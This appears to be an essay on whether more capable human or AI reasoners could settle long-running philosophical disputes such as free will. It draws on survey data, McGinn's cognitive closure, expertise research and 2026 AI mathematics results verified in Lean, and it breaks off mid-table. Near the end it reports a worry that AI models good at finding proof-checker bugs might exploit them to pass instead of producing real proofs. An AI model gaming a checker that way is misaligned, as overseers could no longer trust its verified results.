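# Would More Capable Reasoners Resolve Longstanding Philosophical Disputes?

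## The question and the record of disagreement behind it

Philosophers have argued about free will since antiquity. They disagree about whether people control their actions in the way that moral responsibility seems to require. Much of the dispute concerns determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists hold that a person can act freely even if determinism is true, for instance by acting on her own reasons with nobody forcing her. Libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics) hold that determinism would rule out free action, that people do sometimes act freely, and that determinism is therefore false. Others think that nobody has free will. The dispute continues in recent work such as *Free Will*, in which List, Caruso and Clark (2020) debated List's book *Why Free Will Is Real*.

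A more capable reasoner is a mind, human or artificial, that reasons faster, longer, more accurately or with better concepts than the best human philosophers. Suppose one takes up the question. It has read everything on the subject, makes no logical errors and can keep a thousand-step argument in mind. Would it settle the matter?

Whether more capable reasoners would resolve a longstanding philosophical dispute depends on why it has lasted. If a decisive argument exists and people have failed to find it, a more capable reasoner might find it. But if compatibilists and libertarians mean different things by "free", for example, their dispute may have no single answer.

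### What "resolve" can mean

People call a dispute "resolved" when a reasoner finds the answer, when capable reasoners come to agree, or when human beings come to know the answer. One of these can happen without the others.

Resolving a disputed question, in the strict sense, means finding the correct answer or correctly showing that there is none. One reasoner can do this without convincing anyone else. Suppose compatibilism is true and a machine works out why, using a sound argument. Another machine, just as good at logic, may reject one of the premises because it finds that premise less believable than the denial of the conclusion. Human readers may have no idea which machine to trust. The question would then be resolved, even though capable reasoners still disagree and humans do not know the answer.

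Convergence is the movement of many reasoners towards the same answer, whether or not it is correct. When it comes from something other than insight, such as shared training, it is apparent resolution. Suppose a thousand AI systems all learned from much the same philosophical writing, most of it by compatibilists, and all endorse compatibilism. They would have inherited that answer rather than discovered it, even if it is correct, and if the libertarians are right, they would all share the same mistake. An outsider may struggle to tell apparent resolution from genuine resolution.

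People could come to know the answer to a philosophical question without machines agreeing on it or finding it. For example, a philosopher might find a sound argument that nobody has free will and know its conclusion on that basis. Every capable reasoner might also converge on the truth without people coming to know it. This could happen if the reasons were too long or too strange for people to follow and people had no grounds for trusting the reasoners.

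In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) distinguishes individual from collective knowledge. A good argument can give one philosopher knowledge of a conclusion, such as one about free will, even if her peers reject it. Chalmers thinks he would still know that he is conscious no matter how many colleagues denied that consciousness exists. But a community of experts in serious disagreement does not collectively know the answer, and neither does the wider public that relies on those experts.

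### How little philosophers have converged

The same paper is the standard statement of how far philosophy has fallen short. Chalmers asks three questions about progress in philosophy: whether there is any (the Existence Question), whether there is as much as in science (the Comparison Question), and why there isn't more (the Explanation Question). He takes the answer to the first to be obviously yes and spends the paper on the other two.

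His central thesis is that philosophy has seen no "large collective convergence to the truth" on its big questions. The big questions of a period are those that people in the field would have listed as big when the period began, such as free will, the relation of mind and body, the existence of God and the basic principles of morality. Collective convergence is the rise in agreement on an answer between the start of the period and the end. It is large if it matches what mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology achieved on their own big questions over the same years.

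Chalmers's first piece of evidence is a 2009 survey of professional philosophers. On 23 of its 30 questions, the most popular view drew less than 60% support. The only view to pass 80% was that there is an external world and we can know about it. He then compares two lists of problems from the early twentieth century. David Hilbert posed 23 problems for mathematics in 1900, and by Chalmers's 2014 count mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's problems, and they have come close on almost none.

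The survey evidence is weaker than it looks, because a single survey measures agreement at one moment and the thesis is about change. Chalmers concedes this. A proper test would need the same survey from 1809 and 1909, along with matching surveys of physicists and chemists, and none of these exist. The comparison of Hilbert's list with Russell's covers a century and supports the thesis more strongly, though it relies on only those two lists.

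A common objection is that philosophy seems stuck only because questions stop counting as philosophy once people find a way to answer them. Physics, psychology, logic and linguistics all began as parts of philosophy. Chalmers grants much of this, but replies that progress can be measured from 1809 or 1909, after physics had separated, and that psychology took its methods with it without settling how mind and body are related. He also points out that something about the remaining questions must have kept them in philosophy, which seems right. Still, this pattern matters for any forecast, because today's open questions are the ones human methods have not answered so far, and a reasoner with new methods might find ways to answer a few more.

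The thesis allows that philosophers have made some progress. On Chalmers's optimistic reading, perhaps 10 to 20% more philosophers in 2009 than in 1809 held true beliefs about the big questions of 1809. Philosophers have converged a good deal on smaller questions, especially in agreeing that certain views are false. Nearly all accept, for example, that knowledge is not simply justified true belief, because someone can believe a truth on good evidence and be right only by luck. They also understand far better what each position commits its holder to, but none of this progress settles big questions such as whether people have free will.

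### What philosophers believe

The fullest picture of the present disagreement comes from *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, a larger successor to the 2009 survey. David Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, online, in October and November 2020. The respondents were about 23% of the 7,685 people invited, who were either regular faculty at philosophy departments in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, or philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Everyone got 40 main questions, including the 30 from 2009, so the two surveys can be compared. Each of the other 60 questions went to a random sixth of the respondents, and anyone could volunteer to answer more. Respondents could accept a view or lean towards it, endorse several at once, write in an alternative, or answer that the question was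 too unclear or that there was no fact of the matter.

| Question | Share accepting or leaning towards each view |
|---|---|
| Free will | Compatibilism 59%, libertarianism 19%, no free will 11% |
| Mind | Physicalism (the mind is wholly physical) 52%, non-physicalism 32% |
| God | Atheism 67%, theism 19% |
| Status of morality | Moral realism (there are objective moral facts) 62%, anti-realism 26% |
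| What makes acts right | Virtue ethics (good character) 37%, deontology (duties and rights) 32%, consequentialism (good results) 31% |
| Abstract objects, such as numbers | Nominalism (they do not exist) 42%, Platonism (they do) 38% |

The percentages exclude people who skipped a question or did not know the issue, and most respondents not counted under a listed answer gave some other answer. On what makes acts right, the shares add up to 100% even without the "other" answers, because about 15% of respondents endorsed more than one theory. Philosophers therefore disagree somewhat less on that question than the shares suggest. The rest of the disagreement is hard to explain away. The two-thirds majority for atheism is the closest to consensus in the table, and physicists would consider a question with that level of agreement an open controversy.

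The survey probably understates how much philosophers worldwide disagree, because three in four of those invited did not finish it and its questions come from the analytic, English-speaking tradition. A majority also does not show which view is true unless philosophy tends towards the truth over time, which is part of what is in doubt. Still, when asked how much progress philosophy makes, only 4% of respondents answered "none", while 47% answered "a little" and 42% "a lot".

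Very few philosophers treat the free will question as defective, at least when given a list of options. In PhilPapers' *Free will* results, 2.5% of 1,758 respondents called the question too unclear to answer, about 1% held that there is no fact of the matter, and under 5% were undecided. Almost everyone else took a side or proposed an alternative. This is only weak evidence that the question is sound, because people who have spent years on a question are not neutral judges of whether it is a real one. Chalmers thinks that many debates about free will have a significant verbal element.

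### An old hope

The idea that better reasoning could end philosophical disputes is far older than computers. In the late seventeenth century, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz planned a "universal characteristic", a notation that would represent simple ideas with simple signs and complex ideas with combinations of those signs, and would make every step of reasoning a calculation. In his famous description of it, which Louis Couturat reports in *The Logic of Leibniz* (English translation 2012), two philosophers in dispute would settle the matter without a machine. They would take up their pens, sit down at their abaci, call in a friend if they liked, and say "Let us calculate!" Leibniz's account of why such disputes drag on already included three of the four main modern diagnoses: ordinary words are vague, metaphysics lacks the tests that let a mathematician catch a mistake, and the human mind can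 hold only a few ideas at once.

The system he built was much smaller. In April 1679, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz*, he tried assigning numbers to concepts. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "man", as rational animal, is 6, and "every man is an animal" is true because 2 divides 6. After some false starts, he had a version that gives each term a pair of numbers and correctly sorts valid from invalid syllogisms (two-premise arguments such as "every man is an animal, every animal is mortal, so every man is mortal"). But checking that a conclusion follows is the easier half of the job. To calculate whether a determined act can be free, the disputants would first need the right number for "free", and a compatibilist and a libertarian would assign different ones.

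More recently, the hope has been for a better mind rather than a better notation. Chalmers raised the possibility that people might build artificial beings more intelligent than themselves, which would build still more intelligent ones, until some generation could answer the big questions. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research group Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI could do good philosophy, though without any guarantee that it would solve everything. The biggest obstacle, according to the essay, is that philosophical answers generally can't be verified. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025) tracked philosophers' opinions of AI for three years and found that the philosophers grew more critical. Over the same period, AI-written texts improved rapidly in blind review and passed the average for philosophy PhDs and professors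 on several measures. High marks for an essay on free will do not make its conclusion true, whether an AI or a professor wrote it.

Philosophers are now seriously trying out such systems, and arguing about it. Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026) drew a lively comment thread. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organised an *AI philosophy competition* that closed to entries on 31 October 2026, with Chalmers and Hilary Greaves among the judges and results due at the end of January. Entrants had to explain how they produced each essay.

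### Four diagnoses and their forecasts

There are four competing explanations for the record of disagreement, and they suggest different outcomes for a more capable reasoner. It might resolve a dispute by finding the answer. The dispute might persist among reasoners of any ability. The reasoner might dissolve the dispute, which is also a kind of resolution, by showing that the parties were not disagreeing about a single question that had an answer. Or many reasoners might converge without insight, which would only appear to resolve the dispute.

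Different philosophical disputes may persist for different reasons. Chalmers considers seven explanations, which overlap with these four, and thinks that all of them may be partly right. He is sympathetic to the view that ethics lacks objective truths, suspects that people often talk past one another about free will, and finds it implausible that the mind–body problem is about words. A single dispute can also have several explanations. Once the parties to the free will debate have agreed on what "free" means, they may still face a real question about responsibility, whose answer may be too hard for people to find or impossible to check.

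| Diagnosis | Applied to free will | Forecast for a more capable reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Human minds are too weak | There is an answer, and people lack the concepts or reasoning power to reach it | Resolution, if the reasoner is strong enough; otherwise persistence |
| Philosophy lacks ways to check its answers | There may be an answer, but no proof or experiment decides between compatibilist and libertarian | Persistence, or apparent resolution if the reasoners share training or starting assumptions |
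| There is no fact to find (anti-realism) | Whether an act counts as free depends on people's attitudes and practices of blame, with no further fact behind them | Dissolution; convergence on one side as the objectively correct one would be apparent resolution |
| The parties use words differently (verbal dispute) | Compatibilists and libertarians mean different things by "free", and each side may be right in its own sense | Dissolution of the verbal part; anything left over falls under another diagnosis |

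## The view that human minds are the obstacle

Of the explanations for why philosophical disputes persist, the view that human minds are the obstacle gives the most reason to hope that a more capable reasoner could resolve them. In the strong version of this view, people cannot form the concepts that philosophical answers require, while in the weak version they could work out the answers but lack the memory, time and labour. The philosopher Colin McGinn (1994), in *The Problem of Philosophy*, made much the same distinction between the concepts a mind can have and what it can do with them. He also noted an intermediate possibility, that people might have every concept they need but be unable to combine them into the right kind of theory.

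### Cognitive closure

*Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (McGinn 1989) gave the strong version its main term, cognitive closure. A mind is cognitively closed to a property or a theory if it cannot grasp it using the ways it has of forming concepts. Closure is relative to a kind of mind. Armadillos cannot do elementary arithmetic and monkeys presumably cannot grasp what an electron is, but that does not make arithmetic or electrons eerie. Likewise, something that human minds are closed to could be quite ordinary, and another kind of mind might grasp it easily.

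Daniel Dennett objected in 1991 that the monkey is a poor model for the philosopher. A monkey can neither ask nor answer questions about electrons, so electrons do not baffle it. Philosophers can ask how the brain produces experience, and Dennett saw no reason to think the answer is out of reach if they understand the question.

McGinn's 1989 paper already contained a reply to the claim that whoever can ask a question can also answer it. He imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, which is how David Hume thought human minds work. Such a mind could never form the idea of an atom, but it could still notice that matter behaves in ways that call for an explanation, and it would stay puzzled forever. His later essay *Interrogative Closure* adds that asking questions also requires concepts, and that animals cannot ask every question. So a creature may be able to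 ask some questions that it cannot answer, while others never occur to it. This is a good reply, but it gives no positive reason to think that people can ask questions they cannot answer, and Dennett is right that the monkey does not supply one.

In *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn (1993) extended the idea from consciousness to free will, the self, meaning and knowledge. He tells a parable about intelligent creatures who cannot conceive of gaps inside solid objects. How objects can be cut and squeezed seems to them a deep philosophical puzzle, though we can explain it with simple atomic theory. He suggests that other beings might have solved philosophy early in their history and still be struggling with physics.

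He does not extend the idea to questions of ethics and politics. He puts these in a separate category, "issues", for which no scientific theory is a suitable answer. So even if he is right about consciousness and free will, that does not show whether a better mind would settle what makes acts right.

McGinn lists some signs that a problem may be closed to human minds. Philosophers make little progress on it over generations even though it isn't obviously complex, they feel a kind of intellectual cramp, and they return to the same few unsatisfying options. He thinks they keep moving between four positions on free will and many other topics: reducing the puzzling thing to something ordinary, accepting it as basic and inexplicable, appealing to the supernatural, or denying that it exists. He predicts that they will still be doing this in a million years.

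These signs fit the rival diagnoses just as well. People arguing about a word, or about a question with no fact of the matter, would also keep returning to the same positions. McGinn grants that no crucial experiment could establish or refute his hypothesis. The case for closure therefore has to come from particular problems, and his fullest argument is about consciousness.

### The argument from consciousness

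McGinn assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains how brain activity gives rise to experience. Without such a property, he thinks, consciousness would be a kind of miracle, as life would be if nothing explained how it came from lifeless matter. People could look for P through introspection or by studying the brain. Introspection acquaints them with pain directly but reveals nothing about how pain depends on neurons. Studying the brain relies on the senses, which present things laid out in space. McGinn invites readers to imagine a perceptible feature of brain tissue that would make it clear why the tissue is conscious, though he does not think they will succeed.

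Scientists often go beyond what they can perceive, so this does not yet prove closure. He next argues that scientists introduce unseen things to explain what they have observed, and that their new concepts stay close to the old ones. People got the idea of a molecule, for example, by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects. By this reasoning, a scientist needs only more physical concepts to explain physical observations of the brain. Since she never needs consciousness to explain them, she never needs the property that explains consciousness either.

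His second argument uses bats. A general theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation. To understand that part of the theory, a person would need the concept of what echolocation is like, and people cannot form that concept because they never have the experience. So even if people could solve the problem for humans, they could not solve it for bats or Martians.

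The step about observation looks like the weakest one. A scientist has no obvious reason to start from observations of the brain alone. She also has her own experiences, and she can look for whatever best explains the brain scans and the pains together. Consciousness is then part of what she is trying to explain, so the argument no longer excludes it. McGinn's claim that concepts drawn from one side of the gap cannot bridge it is very close to what he set out to prove. Other philosophers would reject the starting assumption that P exists. If the link between brain and experience is itself a basic law of nature, there is no P for human minds to be closed to.

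### Combining parts under laws

In the 1993 book, McGinn offers a more general conjecture about the limits of human understanding. He suggests that people make sense of a subject by finding its simple elements, the rules for combining them, and the laws by which one arrangement leads to the next. He calls this "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings", or CALM. Physicists treat objects as combinations of particles, linguists treat sentences as combinations of words, and geometers treat figures as combinations of lines and planes. He conjectures that the central problems of philosophy cannot be solved this way, and that people keep trying because this is how human reason makes things intelligible.

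Consciousness seems to resist this kind of explanation because an experience does not appear to be made of smaller spatial parts. Free will resists it because a choice is not a sum of the desires that came before it and does not follow from them by any law we know of. Suppose a woman wants a slice of cake but also wants to stay healthy, and she turns the cake down. McGinn thinks that if her desires caused the refusal in the way a blow causes glass to break, she had no real power to choose otherwise. If nothing caused it and a random event in her brain decided the outcome, she was not in control. He cites the linguist Noam Chomsky, who observes that people can devise theories of what is determined and of what is random, but neither kind seems to fit free choice. Chomsky adds that a Martian with a different kind of mind might find the problem trivial.

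Most philosophers are compatibilists, and they would not accept the first half of that dilemma, since the woman refused the cake for her own reasons. McGinn's view is closer to theirs than his talk of mystery suggests. He argues that freedom requires only that a person's desires leave her choice open, even if the physical state of her brain fixes it. Two people with exactly the same desires could then choose differently, but only if they differed physically.

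If so, he has used ordinary human analysis to answer a large part of the free will question, namely whether free choice can exist in a physically determined world. He leaves how choosing works as a mystery, but closure about that would not stop people from settling the more famous dispute.

Quantum physics raises another doubt about the conjecture. McGinn concedes in a note that it does not fit the CALM pattern, and he takes this to be why people find it so puzzling. But people did discover it, and they use it with great success. It seems that we can find a theory and rely on it without being able to make it intelligible in the way we would like. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, make a similar point against McGinn's claims about consciousness, the self and free will. An answer that never feels satisfying may still be one that people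 can reach. I'd be cautious about applying this to consciousness, since quantum physics gained acceptance through experiments.

### Too little memory and time

In the weak version of this view, the obstacle is limited memory and time rather than missing concepts. Torres (2014) points out in *Transhumanism and Philosophy* that collective knowledge has grown enormously while each person's capacities have stayed about the same, so any one scholar now knows a smaller share of the whole than ever. Philosophers who want to see how everything fits together can't learn or remember enough to do so. A machine could hold all of that knowledge at once, even if it had no concepts that humans lack.

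Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, argues that AI could help because philosophical questions depend on one another across areas. To decide whether determinism rules out free will, for example, a person needs a view about what "could have done otherwise" means, a view about laws of nature, some psychology of decision and a theory of blame. Hardly anyone is expert in all of these. AI agents could search other debates for relevant claims, translate published theories into formal logic and look for counterexamples. Because there is always another counterexample to try, Strohmaier expects results to improve as people spend more on computing.

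Small gains in accuracy can add up when philosophical questions depend on one another. Suppose a verdict on free will rests on ten separate judgments, and a philosopher has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. Her chance of getting all ten right is only about 35%. At 95% per judgment it rises to 60%, and at 99% to 90%. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect. Search alone would not be enough, because a system that tries a million combinations of views while keeping one false assumption will still reach the wrong verdict.

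Strohmaier expects AI to make the most progress in decision theory, axiomatic metaphysics and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief), where a computer can check much of the work. In other areas, he thinks AI could at least help establish which positions remain coherent under scrutiny. His argument relies only on existing technology, which has already disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry, but he concedes that there is no well-documented case yet of AI solving a philosophical problem.

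Universities employ far more philosophers than they did when Russell wrote, and those philosophers have not agreed on answers to Russell's problems. This may not count against the labour explanation, because most of the newcomers are specialists, and ten people who each understand one part of the free will problem are no substitute for one mind that understands all ten parts.

### Careers that reward disagreement

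Philosophers may disagree because their profession rewards disagreement, rather than because their minds are limited. A young philosopher is much more likely to make her name with a clever objection to compatibilism than with a paper agreeing with the compatibilists. Chalmers considers this explanation in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, along with the suggestions that philosophers tolerate more dissent than scientists do and set a higher bar for accepting a view. He has no doubt that social factors affect which views are popular. For example, he thinks W. V. Quine's position of power was one reason many philosophers rejected, for decades, the distinction between truths of meaning, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and other truths.

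If career incentives fully explained philosophical disagreement, somebody might already have the right answer about free will, and her colleagues would have little reason to admit it. A reasoner no cleverer than a good philosopher, but with no reputation to protect, could then resolve many disputes. Chalmers doubts this explanation is enough, because scientists have careers and rivals too. He finds it hard to believe that sociology alone explains why the human genome project produced agreement and work on the mind–body problem did not. More plausibly, ambition and loyalty matter most where the evidence is too weak to settle the question.

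### Improving the philosopher

If human minds are the obstacle, one response is to get better minds. Walker (2002), in *Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy*, calls this "inflationism". Earlier philosophers who noticed the gap between their ambitions and their abilities denied it, reduced their ambitions or carried on despite it. Walker proposes instead to increase the abilities by creating beings as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes.

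Walker's main illustration is a genetically engineered primate. An ape with a human-sized body would have a brain of about 400 cubic centimetres, while a human brain is about 1,300. He conjectures that a primate with a brain of 2,200 would outdo humans by the same margin as humans outdo chimpanzees, and could think about aspects of the universe that no human can. He admits that a larger brain may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this. He also considers computers, and cites a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec that machines able to match or surpass human intelligence would be on sale around 2040.

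Torres (2020) concludes in *The Future of Philosophy is CYBORG* that most philosophers would do better to work on technologies that enhance the mind than on problems that no one has yet solved. In the paper's analogy, a man who wants to move a one-ton boulder can spend years lifting weights and still fail, or he can spend them building a crane. Nick Bostrom suggested more mildly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that people could leave some of philosophy's eternal questions to abler successors and concentrate for now on making sure that there are such successors.

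The advice makes good sense if the weak version is true, but is much less secure if the strong version is. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, Jerry Fodor writes that either we are not smart enough for the mind–body problem or we are "smart in the wrong way", and that these may amount to the same thing. They are quite different for anyone planning to build a better philosopher, because more intelligence would fix the first problem but might not help with the second. McGinn makes this point in a note, where he says that our descendants will still be unable to solve the mind–body problem, however large their frontal lobes become, if they form their concepts from perception and introspection as we do.

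McGinn is also unsure that people should want to lose the limits that make them bad at philosophy. Solving these problems might require us to become a different sort of creature, and he wonders whether human art and personal relationships depend on the same limits. This worry does not apply to building a separate machine and asking it questions, because that does not require changing people.

### Whether another mind would do better

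Even if human minds cannot grasp the answer about consciousness, other minds may be unable to grasp it too. McGinn distinguishes relative closure, where some possible minds could solve a problem, from absolute closure, where none could. He thinks the mind–body problem is absolutely closed if every possible mind forms its concepts from perception and introspection. He can "just about" make sense of a mind that relies on neither source and thinks about brains and experiences the way mathematicians think about numbers. Such a mind might find the problem easy, but McGinn would not be surprised if the closure turned out to be absolute.

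Even if a suitable mind is possible, people might not be able to build it. The strong version of the view is less discouraging on this point than it looks, because builders do not have to understand everything that their creations will understand. Natural selection, a process that involves no understanding, produced minds that grasp quantum physics. AI developers also train systems without knowing in advance which concepts those systems will form.

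Today's training may not produce the right concepts. An AI system that learns the words "free" and "conscious" from human writing learns them from people who, if McGinn is right, lack the right concepts, and it may pick up their confusion. In response to a related worry, Strohmaier says that AI systems no longer get all their abilities from the text they first trained on, because developers now use more varied training. That is true, but much of the newer training uses mathematics and computer code, the subjects in which building up from simple parts under rules works best. A system could become superb at proving theorems and still, on McGinn's view, have only a stronger form of the human habit of thinking this way.

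However, a system that began with human concepts might extend them, as people have done many times when their old concepts failed. Every mathematician who helped to introduce negative numbers, for example, had grown up without them. The strong version therefore needs some reason to think that no such extension could produce the concepts needed to understand consciousness or free choice. McGinn's argument about observation is meant to supply that reason for consciousness. For free will, he offers only the CALM conjecture, and he does so tentatively.

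Consciousness poses an extra difficulty for machines. McGinn holds that a creature cannot form the concept of an experience it never has, and that a creature with no consciousness would not properly appreciate the problem of consciousness. An unconscious AI system would then be worse placed than a human philosopher to solve that problem, however good its logic. A conscious system with experiences unlike ours might be unable to form the concept of human pain, just as we cannot form the concept of what a bat experiences when it echolocates. McGinn's view also raises a difficulty for the mathematical mind he imagines, which would have to understand pain without learning about it through introspection.

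McGinn speculates that the brain monitors its own workings, and that this monitoring system may already represent the property that links brain and experience, in a form that conscious reason cannot access. If he were right, a machine that learned from brain recordings might find something that no book contains. Nobody has found such a representation.

### Sudden thresholds and steady gains

The versions differ over what should happen as reasoners improve. If people are closed to an answer, then giving the same kind of mind more speed or memory should not help. Progress would require a mind that forms different concepts, and it would come suddenly if at all. McGinn also describes a milder condition, "bias", in which a mind's faculties are skewed away from a subject but a roundabout route remains. For example, an adult might laboriously work out a language that no child could pick up naturally.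 With bias, extra effort would bring slow gains.

If the obstacle is a shortage of labour, the gains should be steadier. Better reasoners would settle small, formal questions first, then use the answers to work on larger ones. Because the questions depend on one another, progress might even speed up. If the obstacle is career pressure, most of the improvement should come as soon as reasoners without careers take part, and making them more capable should add little.

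Peter van Inwagen has argued that philosophical questions become answerable at some level of intelligence and that humans are probably below it. As Chalmers reports the argument in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, the lack of progress in philosophy makes it implausible that we are far above that level, and it would be a coincidence if we were only just at it. Chalmers replies that we do seem to be only just at the level needed for science and mathematics. He suggests that we may have crossed a special threshold that puts a very wide range of questions within reach over time, possibly including philosophical ones.

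This reply greatly weakens the coincidence argument. But both sides treat intelligence as a single scale, and McGinn's Martians do not fit on one, since they find free will easy but may struggle with things that human children learn without effort. If philosophical ability can vary independently of other abilities in this way, a system that surpasses every human in mathematics may be no closer to the threshold for solving philosophical problems.

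AI systems have so far advanced much further in mathematics than in philosophy. McGinn would expect this, but it is weak evidence for closure because, as Strohmaier notes, few people have tried to use AI for philosophy on a large scale and nobody has specialised the systems for philosophical originality. A better test would be to apply far more computing power to the problem of free will. If the systems produced thousands of new counterexamples but got no nearer to a verdict, the labour explanation would look doubtful. The failure could then be due to closure, or to the systems having no way to tell a correct verdict from an incorrect one.

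## The view that philosophy lacks ways to check its answers

A reasoner with the concepts it needs could still fail to settle the free will debate if it had no way to discover its mistakes. People get good at tasks when they can see their mistakes. A carpenter who cuts a loose joint finds out the same day, but a philosopher who is wrong about free will may not find out in a whole career. If this is why philosophical disputes last, the problem is philosophy's methods rather than human minds, and a more capable reasoner using the same methods would have the same trouble.

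### What skilled judgment needs

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert judgment, as Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how it fails and Klein had spent much of his showing how well it can work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree that such judgment deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues to the right answer, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

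Nurses in intensive care for newborns, for example, could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Infections produce early signs, and a nurse soon learns whether the baby was ill. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition, because large historical developments are too complex to predict. Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. An expert's confidence does little to distinguish these cases, because it tends to reflect how coherent the information is, and weak information can be very coherent.

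Kahneman and Klein also cite a review of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Mathematicians, physicists, chess masters and livestock judges showed expertise, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges did poorly. Philosophers are on neither list. They would probably do well at some tasks and poorly at others, like auditors, who are good at judging unpaid bills but much worse at spotting fraud.

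When a philosopher proposes a bad definition or an invalid argument, someone usually produces a counterexample quickly. She can see for herself that it works, and over the years she gets better at anticipating such cases. But no later event will show whether an act can be both determined and free. On that question, her feedback is her colleagues' reaction, from which she mostly learns what philosophers find convincing.

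That sort of feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands, he was giving them the disease. A philosophy teacher who finds compatibilism obvious could make a similar mistake by rewarding students who also find it obvious and later counting their agreement as evidence for it.

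Kahneman and Klein studied quick hunches, but their findings also bear on the slow, step-by-step arguments of philosophers. An argument needs premises, and philosophers often accept a premise because it seems right about some imagined case. Careful reasoning carries any error in the premise through to the conclusion. A better objection than the difference in speed is that consistency is also a check. If a philosopher discovers that four of her beliefs conflict, she knows that at least one is false. Philosophers get plenty of feedback of this kind, though it doesn't show them which belief to give up.

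### Mathematics in 2026

Answers are much easier to check in mathematics than in philosophy, and AI systems have improved at mathematics very fast. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg 2026) gives the number of results as 337, while *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) counts 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the model attempted. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

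One of the October papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It states that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on a single line. If true, it gives the best possible estimate of how prime numbers are distributed. According to Leech and colleagues, the model ruled out zeros in the outer quarter of the strip where they might have been, which nobody had done before.

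Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole hypothesis. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude, which he credits with the decisive idea, and he published it as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counts about three famous mathematical problems solved per year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI.

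Nobody has reported anything comparable in philosophy. The feedback diagnosis predicts this contrast, but so does McGinn's conjecture that human-style reasoning suits subjects built up from simple parts. The October papers favour the feedback diagnosis a little. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, whom Weinberg quotes, found them so badly written that people need AI help to read them. The same system, working in a single subject, did superbly at getting proofs right, for which there is a strict test, but badly at explaining them, for which there isn't. OpenAI may have put less effort into the writing, though, so I wouldn't give this much weight.

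### How a proof checker gives feedback

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. To produce one in Lean, a person or an AI system first writes the theorem in Lean's language, with an exact definition of every term, and then writes the proof. A small core program, the kernel, checks each step against a fixed set of rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule.

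This gives developers a way to train a model without a human marker:

1. The model receives a formal statement and produces many attempted proofs.
2. The checker rejects the failures, which at first may be nearly all of them.
3. Training on the successes makes the model more likely to produce steps like those.
4. The improved model tries harder statements, and the cycle repeats.

OpenAI used an early version of this approach, "statement curriculum learning", on olympiad problems when its models could solve them only occasionally. Even rare successes are useful because the checker can find one correct attempt in a thousand. But if a model wrote a thousand essays on free will and one gave the correct answer for the correct reasons, nobody would know which one to train on.

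A checker also lets strangers accept a result that they don't understand. On 21 November, the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, explained in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) why they had full confidence in Alpöge's proof. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that the code's theorem matched that statement exactly. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had then accepted the proof. Yet no one, including Alpöge, can explain the argument from beginning to end (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

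A checker must be hard to fool, especially when the reasoner is capable. The programmer Joachim Breitner recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good that year at finding bugs in proof checkers, and people began to worry that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. He responded by writing a checker that comes with a proof of its reliability. Philosophical essays are usually checked by human readers, and nobody can prove that a reader never accepts a bad argument.

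A checker also can't verify that a formal statement means what people intend. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number that is 3 or more. The obvious Lean version of this statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard also reports that about 290 of OpenAI's October theorems came with Lean code, and that in around 38 of those cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

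Mathematicians agree about what a theorem is meant to be, so an expert can usually catch a formal statement that gets it wrong. In the free will debate, choosing the formal definition of "free" would already be taking a side.

### What a proof leaves open

Philosophers do have proofs, and a puzzle from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the mere addition paradox, is a good example of how much a proof can settle. Suppose that a number can measure how well a person's life goes. An excellent life scores 100, and any life above zero is worth living. Compare three populations:

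| Population | People and welfare | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
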